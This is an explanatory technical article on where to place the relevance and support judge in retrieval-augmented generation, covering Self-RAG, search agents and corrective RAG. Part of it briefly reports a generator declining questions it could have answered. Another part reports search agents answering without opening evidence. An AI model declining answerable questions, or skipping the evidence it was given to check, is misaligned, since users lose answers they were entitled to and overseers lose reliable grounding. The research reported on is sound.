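# Reflection Tokens Inside the Generator or a Separate Retrieval Evaluator: Where to Put the Judge in Retrieval-Augmented Generation

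## What a retrieval-augmented system has to judge, and where the judge can sit

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model passages from a document collection or the web along with each question it has to answer. A retriever fetches candidate passages, and the language model, called the generator, reads them with the question and writes the answer. In the classic version, one neural network converts the question into a list of numbers and a second does the same for every passage. The retriever returns the passages whose lists best match the question's, and these go into the generator's prompt as text. *Engineering the RAG Stack* (Wampler, Nielson and Seddighi, 2026) lists the advantages: operators can update the collection without retraining the model, they can replace one part and keep the rest, and an answer can cite the passage it came from.

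A retriever set to return ten passages returns ten whether or not any of them contains the answer. It scores passages by their resemblance to the question, and a passage can closely resemble a question but be about something else. So the system needs a judge, a component that decides whether the passages are useful and whether the answer follows from them. Some researchers train the generator to do this itself. Others use a second, smaller model, and a third group attaches the judge to the generator as a removable part.

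### One question and three passages

"What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" is a question from PopQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, many of them about obscure people. The benchmark accepts "politician" because the question refers to Henry Master Feilden, the Conservative member of Parliament for Blackburn from 1869 to 1875. A copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, includes 20 passages that a retriever returned for this question. Two are about the politician, at ranks 1 and 11. Seven are about Henry Wemyss Feilden, an army officer who explored the Arctic. Most of the others are about the Feilden family name or architects called Feilden, and one is about an American officer called Selden. The scores differ little, from 1.70 for the top passage to 1.57 for the first one about the explorer and 1.45 for the last, which describes an architecture firm's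 charity.

Three invented passages, two of them modelled on that list, are enough to show what a judge is up against:

- Passage A: "Henry Master Feilden (1818–1875) was a Conservative politician who represented Blackburn in Parliament."
- Passage B: "Colonel Henry Wemyss Feilden (1838–1921) was a naturalist, Arctic explorer and British Army officer."
- Passage C: "Sourdough bread rises because wild yeast in the dough gives off carbon dioxide."

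A good judge can easily keep A and reject C. B is harder because the name matches and the passage accurately states an occupation. If the question means the politician, B is about the wrong man and the judge should reject it. But the question does not say which man it means, and a judge that sees only B has no evidence that a second Henry Feilden exists. Seeing A and B together reveals the ambiguity, and the sensible response is to name both men or ask which one the user means. *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) shows a system that reads passages on both Feildens and concludes that it needs clarification. Models have often done worse. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) tested the language models of the time on documents about different people with the same name, and the models frequently merged the facts or gave answers that left it unclear which person they described.

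### What bad passages do to an answer

Retrieval can raise or lower a model's accuracy. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) report in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* that adding retrieved passages raised ChatGPT's accuracy on PopQA from 29.3% to 50.8%, but lowered it on PubHealth, a set of health claims to mark true or false, from 70.1% to 54.7%.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, worked out how to measure the harm in a single passage. They gave a model one irrelevant passage and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage p on question q is the probability that the model answers anyway:

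DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

They then placed distracting passages next to the passage that held the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.6% with the right passage alone, 80.1% with a weak distractor added (distracting effect under 0.2) and 73.9% with a hard one (over 0.8). Across seven models, a hard distractor lowered scores by roughly 6 to 11 points. A better retriever does not solve this problem and may make it worse. The irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were the most distracting, and adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the results, made the top few more distracting on average.

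Passage B is a true statement about the wrong person, time or place, a type of passage that *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) isolated. The paper tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, each only on multiple-choice questions it already answered correctly without a passage. Adding one statement of this type moved the model to the matching wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, but in only 0.9% when the right passage was also present. False statements about the right subject misled the models far more often, in 75.4% of cases alone and 21.0% alongside the right passage.

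Irrelevant documents can still lower the scores of stronger models. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, gave newer models a source document together with documents on similar topics that lacked the answer. Adding four of these documents lowered gpt-5-mini's score from 76.3% to 70.7%, compared with 74.8% when the four were random documents of similar length. The score of gemini-3.5-flash barely changed (73.3% to 72.6%). These losses are small, but the right document was always in the prompt. In the test that *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes, the documents never contained the answer, and scores fell by 30–40% relative to the same model with no documents. Training on examples with irrelevant documents cut the relative drop to 10%. The harm also varies by task. When *URAG* (2026) added ten random documents to each retrieved set, accuracy fell sharply on two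 tasks but did not fall on a third, which the underlying model already handled well.

Besides giving wrong answers, a generator can decline too readily. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a generator told to answer only from its passages, which declined in all 147 runs when given three true but off-topic passages. It did about six points better with no passages and a different instruction than with ordinary retrieved passages, so it was declining questions it could have answered. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite tendency. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when given no passages, but only 18.6% when given them. Some of that drop was appropriate because the passages often contained the answer. But when they did not, the models in that study still tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined.

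This evidence suggests that a judge helps most when the retriever has missed the right passage, because a strong generator can handle most of the irrelevant text by itself when the right passage is present.

### Five judgements

Judging whether a retrieved passage is good involves several questions. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) define four judgements in *Self-RAG*, and Joren and colleagues define a judgement about sufficiency.

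| Judgement | What the judge reads | Verdicts | The Feilden question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to retrieve | The question and any answer so far | Yes, no, or continue | Yes, the man is obscure |
| Relevance | The question and one passage | Relevant or irrelevant | A is relevant; B and C are not |
| Sufficiency | The question and all the passages | Sufficient or insufficient | A is enough; C is not |
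| Support | The question, a passage and the answer | Full, partial or none | A supports "politician"; B does not |
| Usefulness | The question and the answer | 1 to 5 | "Politician" scores high; his date of birth scores low |

When an answer needs several facts, a passage can be relevant without being sufficient. Joren and colleagues use the example of a question about where Bob was born. One passage names Bob's mother, Alice, and another states that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Both are relevant but neither is sufficient alone, so a judge that scores passages one at a time cannot determine whether they are sufficient together.

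Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if the information in it supports some plausible answer to the question. The judge does not need to know the right answer, which makes the test usable in a live system. By this definition, passage B alone is sufficient, since "Arctic explorer" is a plausible occupation. Joren and colleagues accept this, and mention two people with the same name as a case where the context can support a different answer from the benchmark's. A and B together are also sufficient, because they contain enough to tell the two men apart and to answer for either.

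Support judgements have a similar limit, because they compare a written statement with a passage. "Henry Feilden was an Arctic explorer" follows from passage B, so a support judge should pass it, even though PopQA would mark it wrong. If a passage falsely stated that Henry Master Feilden of Blackburn was a brewer, it would be relevant and sufficient, it would fully support the answer "brewer", and that answer would look useful. None of the five judgements covers whether the source is true. This matters because false passages were the ones that kept misleading models in the *MisleadQA* tests even when the right passage was present. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports a comparable effect on MedQA, a set of medical questions, where altering one document in an adequate set so that it conflicted with the rest cut accuracy from 35.1% to 22.8%.

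Most judges produce a score, and the system needs a threshold at which its behavior changes. In Self-RAG, the operator can set a threshold for retrieval, and the system fetches passages if the probability of "yes" among the possible retrieval verdicts exceeds it. Yan and colleagues use two thresholds on relevance. If at least one passage scores above the upper threshold, the system keeps the retrieved set and refines it. If every passage scores below the lower one, the system discards them all and searches the web. Otherwise, it refines the retrieved set and also searches the web. On PopQA, according to *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026), the two values are 0.59 and −0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1. The lower value is so close to the bottom of the scale that the system discards the retrieved set only when the judge rates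 every passage as almost certainly irrelevant. A threshold does not correct a bad score. If the retriever finds only passage B and the judge gives it 0.7, the system passes the text about the explorer to the generator.

### Three placements and five points of comparison

An internal judge is an ability trained into the generator's own weights. In Self-RAG, the generator writes reflection tokens within its text, which are special vocabulary items that stand for verdicts such as "relevant" or "fully supported". A separate judge is another model, usually much smaller than the generator. In corrective RAG, it is a retrieval evaluator that scores each question-passage pair before the generator writes anything. An adapter judge is a small set of added weights that makes the generator act as a judge for one task. Developers can train or remove these weights without changing the rest of the network.

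People who rely on the answers will first want to know whether the judge improves them. Counting errors isn't enough to tell, because a system can make fewer errors by refusing to answer. When Wang and colleagues told their models to use only applicable passages and otherwise abstain, the models were misled about half as often, mainly because they abstained far more, and accuracy dropped even when the right passage was present. Measuring answer quality therefore means counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

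It also matters whether the judge's errors are independent of the generator's. If the generator mistakes the explorer for the politician, a judge with the same blind spot will approve the mistake, and the user will get an error that has passed a check. Error correlation is the degree to which two models are wrong on the same items more often than chance would predict. A separate model may still share many of the generator's errors. Amiraz and colleagues found, across three model families, that passages which strongly distract one model tend to distract others too. They tested generators, not small purpose-trained judges, so their finding suggests this risk but doesn't measure how such judges behave.

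A judge is auditable if a person can check it. After a wrong answer about Feilden, an investigator would want to see what score passage B received and what the system did with it, and would want to run the judge by itself on a few hundred labelled examples of people who share a name. If that reveals a fault, it matters whether the operator can retrain the judge alone, because a fix that also changes how the generator writes means testing everything again. Joren and colleagues saw a similar side effect when they fine-tuned the model Mistral 3 to say "I don't know". Fine-tuning could make it abstain more, but it then gave fewer correct answers.

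Finally, judging takes computing time on every question, often on every passage, and users wait while it happens. An operator who finds the judge too expensive may run it on only a sample of questions or leave it out, and the remaining answers then go unchecked. Papers in this field often call their judges "lightweight", but this only means small relative to some other model. Yan and colleagues use the word for an evaluator with 0.77 billion parameters, which they compare with Self-RAG's 7-billion-parameter critic. That critic labels training data and does not run when Self-RAG answers a question, so the comparison is less favourable to the evaluator than it looks. Joren and colleagues describe a judge with 24 billion parameters as "small and efficient", though it is larger than either of the complete generators, of 7 and 13 billion parameters, that Asai and colleagues trained.

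## Judging inside the generator: reflection tokens and what followed them

Asai and colleagues proposed Self-RAG in October 2023 to fix two faults in the retrieval systems of the time. Those systems fetched a fixed number of passages for every request, even a request for a poem, and did not check whether the passages supported the answer. In Self-RAG, the generator judges whether to retrieve passages and whether they support its answer, predicting each judgment the same way it predicts the next word.

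### The case for an internal judge

Much of Self-RAG's appeal is that, once trained, it needs only a retriever and one language model. Other groups were already using a second model to filter or compress passages before the generator saw them, but Self-RAG uses one only to prepare its training data. Asai and colleagues also present the training as less computationally demanding than reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train a model towards people's preferences. That method relies on a separate reward model during training, whereas Self-RAG's generator learns from text that already contains the verdicts.

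An internal judge can also work while the answer is being written. Self-RAG assesses each sentence against the passage it came from, so it can choose a better candidate over a poor one before generating the next sentence. A filter that runs before generation can assess the passages but not how the generator uses them. The generator can also request new passages partway through, when the answer moves on to something the earlier ones do not cover. Each sentence stays linked to its passage and assessment, which give the reader a citation and some indication of how far to trust the sentence.

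Asai and colleagues mainly emphasize the control that reflection tokens give the operator. Every verdict comes with a probability, and the operator chooses how much each probability counts. The same model can therefore serve one task that needs strict sourcing and another that needs fluent prose, without further training. A separate judge also gives the operator control, through an adjustable threshold, but only the internal judge's verdicts guide the writing sentence by sentence.

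### Four types of token

Self-RAG has four groups of reflection tokens, one for each judgement: Retrieve for whether to fetch passages, IsRel for relevance, IsSup for support and IsUse for usefulness. The Retrieve value "continue" means the system should keep using the passage it already has. A passage that contradicts the generated sentence counts as no support. IsUse measures whether the response is helpful and informative, regardless of whether it is true.

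There is no token for sufficiency. The generator comes closest when it predicts that it needs to retrieve again.

### How the generator learns them

Labelling every sentence by hand would have cost too much, so Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 do it, with a separate instruction for each token type. They used the resulting labels, about 47,000 in total, ranging from 3,831 for usefulness to 19,317 for relevance, to train a critic, a copy of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. On held-out examples, the critic matched GPT-4 on 93.8% of retrieval labels and 93.5% of support labels, but on only 80.2% for relevance and 73.5% for usefulness. The usefulness errors mostly confused scores of 4 and 5, which hardly matters. The relevance errors matter more, because a system that misjudges relevance may keep the passage about the wrong Henry Feilden. The critic's size was not obviously the cause, since a critic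 with 3 billion parameters did slightly better on relevance, at 82.0%.

The critic then annotated 145,619 existing instruction-answer pairs. For each sentence of an answer, it predicted whether a passage would help. If so, the retriever fetched several, and the critic rated each one's relevance and how well it supported the sentence. The procedure inserted one passage and its ratings into the text without changing the answer's wording. Asai and colleagues print a training example that asks when season 7 of *The Walking Dead* came out, where the original answer was just a date. The expanded version adds a call for retrieval, a passage about the season and the label "relevant" before the date, and the label "fully supported" and a usefulness score of 5 after it.

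The generator, a Llama 2 model with 7 or 13 billion parameters, trains on this expanded text with the ordinary objective of predicting the next token:

maximise log p(y, r | x)

Here x is the question or instruction, y the answer and r the reflection tokens. The training objective excludes the passages, so the generator learns to use them as input without learning to reproduce them.

The generator thus learns to imitate a critic that learned to imitate GPT-4, and it can inherit mistakes from either step. The procedure for building the training text chose from passages that were relevant and gave full or partial support, and inserted a failing passage only when there were none. Unfavourable verdicts are therefore rarer in the training text than among the passages a retriever returns. The verdicts also concern answers that other people or models wrote, so the generator never sees labelled examples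 of its own errors. Either feature of the data could make the generator too lenient towards itself, although in small checks, people mostly agreed with its tokens.

Some training examples contain an irrelevant passage. In one answer about delegating work, a passage on software design workshops precedes a sentence about asking a graphic designer to make the invitations. The critic marked the passage irrelevant, but the sentence stays in the example. The generator learns from such examples to flag a useless passage and continue from its own knowledge. Readers can see from the flag that the sentence may have no source.

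### From verdicts to a choice of sentence

Self-RAG answers a question one sentence at a time. For each sentence, the generator first predicts the Retrieve token. If the system retrieves, the generator processes each passage separately and in parallel. It predicts the passage's relevance, writes a candidate sentence from it, and then judges how well the passage supports the candidate and how useful the candidate is. The system ranks the candidates and, by default, keeps the best two partial answers as it moves to the next sentence. This is a beam search, which explores several continuations without following all of them. If the system does not retrieve, the generator writes the sentence without passages and judges only its usefulness.

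If the operator has set a retrieval threshold δ, it replaces the generator's own choice, and the system retrieves when

p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)] > δ

Asai and colleagues set δ to 0.2 for most tasks. At that value, the system retrieves even when the generator gives "no" three times the probability of "yes", because "yes" then has a 0.25 share of their combined probability. The published results therefore come from a system that strongly favours retrieval. For long answers that need citations, they set δ to 0, so the system in effect always retrieves.

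Each judgement on a candidate becomes a score through its token probabilities:

s_rel = p(relevant) / [p(relevant) + p(irrelevant)]

s_sup = [p(full) + 0.5 × p(partial)] / [p(full) + p(partial) + p(none)]

s_use = [−p(1) − 0.5 × p(2) + 0.5 × p(4) + p(5)] / [p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + p(4) + p(5)]

Relevance and support run from 0 to 1, and usefulness from −1 to 1. The score of a candidate sentence y_t, given the passage d and the text before it, is

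f = p(y_t | x, d, y_<t) + w_rel × s_rel + w_sup × s_sup + w_use × s_use

with default weights of 1.0 for relevance, 1.0 for support and 0.5 for usefulness. The first term is the likelihood, the probability that the generator gives to the sentence itself. Taken as written, it is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the sentence and will usually be close to zero, so the verdicts do most of the choosing.

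For example, suppose the retriever finds two passages about Henry Feilden the politician. Candidate sentence A stays close to one passage. Candidate B, drawn from the other, is livelier but adds that his constituents adored him, which its passage does not mention. For candidate A, the generator assigns a probability of 0.60 to full support, 0.30 to partial support and 0.10 to none, which gives a support score of 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.75. If the two sentences are equally likely, their likelihood does not affect the comparison.

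| | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | Total, default weights | Total, support weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.975 | 1.225 |
| Candidate B | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 1.725 | 1.375 |

Candidate A wins under the default weights. Without the support score, B wins, and the answer contains an invented detail. The two tie at a support weight of 0.375. An operator can switch between these outcomes by changing one number, which is the kind of control Asai and colleagues intended.

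The total only ranks candidates, so if every passage is about the explorer, the system still returns the best sentence about him. An operator can set a minimum standard with a hard constraint, such as discarding every candidate with the verdict "no support". That wouldn't help here, because the passages fully support the sentences about the explorer. The generator also doesn't compare the passages side by side, since it writes each candidate from a single passage.

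### What the ablations found

Asai and colleagues tested each part of the design by removing it from a 7-billion-parameter version trained on 50,000 examples. They used PopQA, PubHealth and 150 questions from ASQA, which calls for longer answers with citations. A variant trained on plain instruction-answer pairs, without passages or tokens, fell far behind the full system, as did one always trained with the top-ranked passage but without tokens. At answering time, using only the top passage caused a large drop on PopQA and ASQA, and removing the support score lowered results on ASQA.

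These tests are good evidence for the whole method but weaker evidence for the tokens alone. The variant without tokens also cannot generate from several passages and keep the best result, so some of the gap may come from having several attempts, which a separate judge could also rank.

A full-scale comparison has a related weakness, though the pattern of its results is informative. Asai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the same instruction-answer pairs, without reflection tokens or passages, and gave it retrieved passages only at test time.

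| Measure | Llama 2 7B, same pairs, no tokens | Self-RAG 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA accuracy | 48.7% | 54.9% |
| PubHealth accuracy | 64.3% | 72.4% |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy (science exam questions) | 65.8% | 67.3% |
| ASQA correctness | 31.0 | 30.0 |
| ASQA citation precision | 5.0 | 66.9 |

Citation precision measures whether the cited passages fully support the statements that cite them. It rose more than thirteenfold, while the correctness of the long answers fell by a point. The baseline had not been trained to use passages, so its score of 5.0 is easy to beat. Self-RAG's clearest gain on these long answers is still in sourcing, which users who want to check an answer may value more than the modest accuracy gains elsewhere.

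Self-RAG also relies heavily on the passages it retrieves. Asai and colleagues counted how often a model's correct short answers were missing from the passages, meaning that the model had supplied them from memory. This was true of 2% of Self-RAG's correct answers, compared with 15% to 20% for the general-purpose models they tested. A reader can therefore trace nearly all of Self-RAG's correct short answers to a passage. The risk is that the model rarely answers correctly when the retriever has failed.

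Raising the support weight on ASQA increased citation precision without retraining, but it lowered fluency as measured by MAUVE, a score that compares generated text with human writing. Asai and colleagues explain that longer, more fluent sentences tend to make more claims, some of which go beyond the source. The effect of the retrieval threshold depends on the task. On their project page, Asai and colleagues report that retrieving less often cut performance by a relative 40% on PopQA, which asks about obscure people, but by only 2% on PubHealth. An operator would have to measure this effect on their own questions before choosing a threshold.

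Asai and colleagues also trained versions on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 labelled examples as well as the full set. Performance generally rose with the amount of data, most of all on PopQA and in citation precision on ASQA. The version of Llama 2 without tokens gained much less when its training data grew from 50,000 to 150,000 examples. They took these results as a sign that still more data would help, but the results also mean a good internal judge of this type needs a lot of machine-made labels.

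### Search agents replace the tokens with reasoning

In March 2025, several groups published ways to train an internal judge without such labels. Their systems are search agents, which are language models that write their own search queries, read the results and decide whether to search again. These agents build on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning RAG via System 1 or System 2* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the main idea as making the search engine part of the environment in which the model learns by trial and error.

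In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave the model a short instruction to reason each time new information arrives, search if some knowledge is missing, and answer when nothing more is needed. The model writes each query between markers. When it closes a query, the system pauses generation, runs the search and appends the top three passages before the model continues. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the system inserts a sentence telling it to rethink. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches its action limit.

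The markers label the agent's actions, not its judgements. For the Feilden question, an agent might search for the name, read passages A and B, write that they concern two different men, and search again for "Henry Feilden MP". Its relevance judgement is somewhere in the text it writes, and its sufficiency judgement shows only in whether it searches again or answers.

Jin and colleagues reward only the final answer. The reward is 1 if it exactly matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model:

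E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(trained model ‖ original model)

KL measures how far the two models' output probabilities differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. There is no reward for good queries or sound judgments of passages. Like Self-RAG, Search-R1 excludes the retrieved text from the training objective. When Jin and colleagues included it, average accuracy across seven question sets fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

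*ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly more forgiving reward, the F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference. An answer with no overlap still gets 0.1 if it follows the required format, and 0 otherwise. If the reference is "politician", the answer "conservative politician" would get 0 under exact match but gets two thirds under F1.

A reward for the answer can shape a judgement about passages because the model makes several attempts at each question and learns from the differences. Chen and colleagues give attempt i the value

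A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the Feilden question. Two answer "politician" and score 1. The other two rely on passage B, answer "Arctic explorer" in the right format, and score 0.1. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation 0.45, so the good attempts get +1 and the bad ones −1. Training then makes the text of the good attempts more likely, including any remark that passage B is about the wrong man, and the text of the bad attempts less likely. Over thousands of questions, habits of judgement that lead to right answers should become more common. Chen and colleagues report that the model began to reflect on its steps and correct itself, although they had given it no examples of reasoning to copy.

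A weakness of this reward is that it has no term for support. An attempt that ignored both passages and guessed "politician" from memory would also get +1, as would one that reached the right answer through a mistaken verdict. Self-RAG's training data directly labels whether a passage supports a sentence, whereas a search agent has to learn that relying on what the passages support usually leads to a higher reward.

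### What the change gained and lost

The gains in accuracy are large, particularly on multi-hop questions, which need facts from more than one passage. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Search-R1 averaged 43.1% across the seven sets, compared with 30.4% for the same family of model with ordinary retrieval. On the multi-hop set Bamboogle, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 43.2%. A version trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine averaged 27.6%, so practice at reasoning alone does not explain the result. Chen and colleagues trained on the 19,938 questions of a single multi-hop set, MuSiQue, and their 7-billion-parameter models beat the best baseline by an average of 15.8 points across four sets. *R1-Searcher* (2025) describes a similar system that trains in two stages, also with rewards for outcomes, and can switch from a fixed collection to live web search.

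It is hard to say how much of this comes from better judging. The baselines with retrieval were prompted, not trained for the task, and a search agent may gain as much from writing better queries as from rejecting bad passages. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues include Self-RAG in their main comparisons. Their figures are also not directly comparable with Self-RAG's published ones, because Jin and colleagues require an exact match, while Self-RAG's tests accept any response that contains the answer.

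The ability also depends on the starting model. When Jin and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter base model with their default method, it scored 4.9% on MuSiQue and 8.8% on Bamboogle, hardly better than ordinary retrieval at 4.7% and 8.0%. The version that started from an instruction-tuned model scored 10.3% and 26.4%. An outcome reward can only reinforce good judgements that the model already makes sometimes. A weak model may make too few to learn from, though Jin and colleagues do not test this explanation.

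Written reasoning is better suited to cases like the two Feildens because a search agent has access to all the results so far and can detect that they describe different people, while Self-RAG's generator writes each candidate from one passage. The agent can also express judgments that no token covers, such as that a passage is probably right but out of date. Training it requires only questions with reference answers, which are much cheaper to obtain than tens of thousands of GPT-4 labels.

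The drawback is that the judgements no longer come in a fixed form. With reflection tokens, an operator can count how often the generator called a passage irrelevant, set a threshold on a token's probability, or raise the weight on support. A paragraph of reasoning has no ready score to use for these purposes. Someone would have to read it or have another model classify it, and that model would again be a separate judge. The operator also loses most of the ability to adjust the system without retraining. They can still rewrite the instruction or limit the number of searches, but there is no support weight to change.

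### Agents that answer without reading

Self-RAG also requires the model to judge whether each retrieved passage is relevant and whether each sentence written from a passage is supported by it. An agent that controls its own steps can skip the evidence. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its agents had a search tool that returned five short snippets and a reading tool that opened the full text behind a snippet. The main data covers 12,000 runs on three multi-hop datasets, with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5-mini as the agents.

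Roh and Han call a wrong answer a discipline failure if the agent had not properly inspected the evidence. Most often, it had opened nothing. The label also covers answers that appeared only in a snippet, and runs in which the text the agent read mentioned too few of the names in the question. With gpt-5-mini on its lowest reasoning setting, discipline failures made up 13.3% of runs on HotpotQA, 22.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 57.0% on MuSiQue. The agent got 65.8% of the MuSiQue questions wrong, so most of its errors there were discipline failures. The categories for partial reading are less certain because they rely on matching names, but the agent opened nothing and answered wrongly in 51.5% of MuSiQue runs.

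The agent might have been wrong even if it had read a passage. To test this, Roh and Han added a rule called READ-GATE, which rejects any final answer until the agent has opened at least one passage, and reran the questions on which the agent had read nothing. Accuracy rose from 58.1% to 73.0% on HotpotQA, by 19.9 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and by 14.9 points on MuSiQue. Across all questions, including those where the agent had read without being forced to, the gains were 3.2, 5.3 and 9.4 points. On the two datasets with labelled evidence, 94% of the forced reads opened a passage that supported the correct answer.

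Simpler remedies worked less well. Instructing the agent to read made it skip less often but did not improve accuracy as much. Pasting the top passage into the conversation, without requiring the agent to open it, changed accuracy by −0.1, −7.4 and +3.9 points on the three sets. Roh and Han suggest that choosing to read makes the model use the text, but acknowledge that their tests do not establish the mechanism.

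More reasoning had mixed effects. Moving gpt-5-mini from its lowest reasoning setting to medium cut discipline failures to 4.5%, 5.7% and 21.7%, and reduced errors after reading. But allowing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,024 tokens of hidden thinking made the agent skip reading more often on every set. The increase was 42.6 percentage points on MuSiQue, where the agent lost a net 73 correct answers out of 1,000.

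Compulsory reading does not always improve accuracy, either. At medium effort, READ-GATE left accuracy unchanged on HotpotQA and lowered it by 7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4 on MuSiQue, in samples of 100 questions each. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, every answer that the rule made wrong came from a run that had reached its step limit. The extra demands slow down an agent that already reads reliably.

Roh and Han tested small general-purpose models that follow a prompt, and they leave larger ones to future work. Their rates do not carry over to Search-R1 or ReSearch, which put the retrieved passages straight into the model's context, so the model has no reading step to skip. Such an agent could still ignore the passages and answer from memory. Counting unopened passages would not detect that failure, and a reward for the final answer would not penalise it when the remembered answer was right.

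## Judging passages with a small separate model: corrective RAG

Self-RAG and the search agents rely on the generator to detect useless passages, and Roh and Han's agents often answered without opening a passage at all. In January 2024, three months after Self-RAG, Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) published corrective RAG, which uses a second, much smaller model to judge relevance. This retrieval evaluator's scores determine what text the generator receives. Within weeks they also released the evaluator's trained weights and training data, so other groups can run the same evaluator.

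### The case for a separate judge

Yan and colleagues write that in ordinary RAG any "unsuccessful retrieval can result in an unsatisfactory response", however able the generator is. If a judge checks the passages first, the system can remove misleading text before it reaches the generator, and can look elsewhere when the collection holds nothing useful. Self-RAG can reject a poor sentence, but only after writing it. When Yan and colleagues deleted good passages at random to imitate a weak retriever, Self-RAG's accuracy fell less steeply with correction than without it.

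Yan and colleagues also call the method "plug-and-play". The evaluator changes only the text in the prompt, which any language model can read, and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. An operator can therefore switch to a better generator and keep the same evaluator, whereas Self-RAG needs a generator that has already learned the reflection tokens. They ran the evaluator with plain Llama 2, with the version of Llama 2 trained for Self-RAG, and inside the full Self-RAG procedure. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* confirms that the evaluator also works with a generator from another family.

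A separate judge can work with any generator, but it helps some more than others. On PopQA, corrective RAG beat ordinary RAG by 19.0 points with Self-RAG's generator but by only 2.1 with plain Llama 2. On PubHealth, according to the first version of the paper by Yan and colleagues, plain Llama 2 scored 9.1% with or without correction because it mostly failed to reply "true" or "false", a problem that better passages cannot fix.

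The third argument is that the evaluator is small. It has 0.77 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as the generators Yan and colleagues used. They report that fine-tuning it took much less graphics memory than running Llama 2, which took more than 40 gigabytes.

Corrective RAG is abbreviated CRAG, which is also the name of an unrelated benchmark. The Comprehensive RAG Benchmark (*CRAG*, 2024) has 4,409 questions with answers, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). A score "on CRAG" normally refers to the benchmark.

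### From scores to actions

The evaluator is a fine-tuned copy of T5-large, a language model from 2020. It takes the question joined to one passage and outputs a score from −1 (irrelevant) to 1 (relevant). The retriever generally supplies ten passages, so the evaluator runs ten times, scoring each passage without access to the others.

Yan and colleagues call the three possible actions "Correct", "Incorrect" and "Ambiguous". With an upper threshold τ⁺ and a lower threshold τ⁻, only the highest score matters for the choice between them:

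s_max = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_k)

Correct if s_max > τ⁺; Incorrect if s_max < τ⁻; Ambiguous otherwise

On PopQA the thresholds are 0.59 and −0.99. The example below uses invented scores for the passages about Feilden the politician (A), Feilden the explorer (B) and sourdough bread (C).

| Passages retrieved, with scores | Highest score | Action | Text the generator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.92, B 0.35, C −0.998 | 0.92 | Correct | Refined text from the retrieved passages |
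| B 0.35, C −0.998 | 0.35 | Ambiguous | Refined text from the retrieved passages, plus text from the web |
| C −0.998, another bread passage −0.995 | −0.995 | Incorrect | Text from the web only |

"Correct" describes the retrieval and promises nothing about the answer, since the evaluator judges neither sufficiency nor support.

Because a single high score triggers Correct, retrieving more passages raises the chance of a false alarm, which makes the system skip a web search that might have found the right page. Suppose the evaluator scores an irrelevant passage above the upper threshold 5% of the time. If all ten passages are irrelevant and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Errors on similar passages would tend to coincide, which lowers the figure.

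### Strips and searches

Even a relevant passage contains sentences that have nothing to do with the question, so the system cuts the retrieved passages into "strips". A passage of one or two sentences stays whole, and a longer one becomes several strips of a few sentences each. The same evaluator scores every strip against the question. The system discards strips that score below −0.5, keeps at most the best five, and joins them in order. The released code can split passages by a fixed number of words, split them at the ends of sentences, or leave them whole.

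In the first row of the table, this step removes the sourdough passage but keeps passage B, about the explorer. Refinement covers everything the retriever returned, and passage B is a single strip with a score of 0.35, well above −0.5. The generator therefore receives text about both Feildens and can detect the ambiguity, though a weak generator may merge the two men. The real PopQA list has far more passages about the explorer than about the politician, so with a limit of five strips, text about the explorer could fill most of the places.

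Splitting a passage into strips can also remove the context that shows a strip is relevant. For example, a strip that begins "He sat for Blackburn" doesn't name Feilden, and the evaluator scores it without the sentence before it.

For the web search, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, first rewrites the question as up to three keywords. The prompt's first example rewrites the Feilden question as "Henry Feilden, occupation". A commercial search service then returns the top five results, with Wikipedia pages first because they are more likely to be reliable. The system extracts the text of these pages, and the evaluator selects the relevant paragraphs the same way it selects strips.

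The keywords do not specify which Henry Feilden the user means, so the search may return the explorer again. The preference for Wikipedia suits PopQA particularly well, because every question in it is about a subject with a Wikipedia page. Searching the public web would not help a company whose retriever has missed an internal memo.

### Setting the thresholds

On PopQA, Incorrect occupies only the bottom 0.5% of the scale, Correct the top 20.5%, and Ambiguous the remaining 79%. If the second bread passage in the table had scored −0.98, the system would have chosen Ambiguous and tried to refine both passages.

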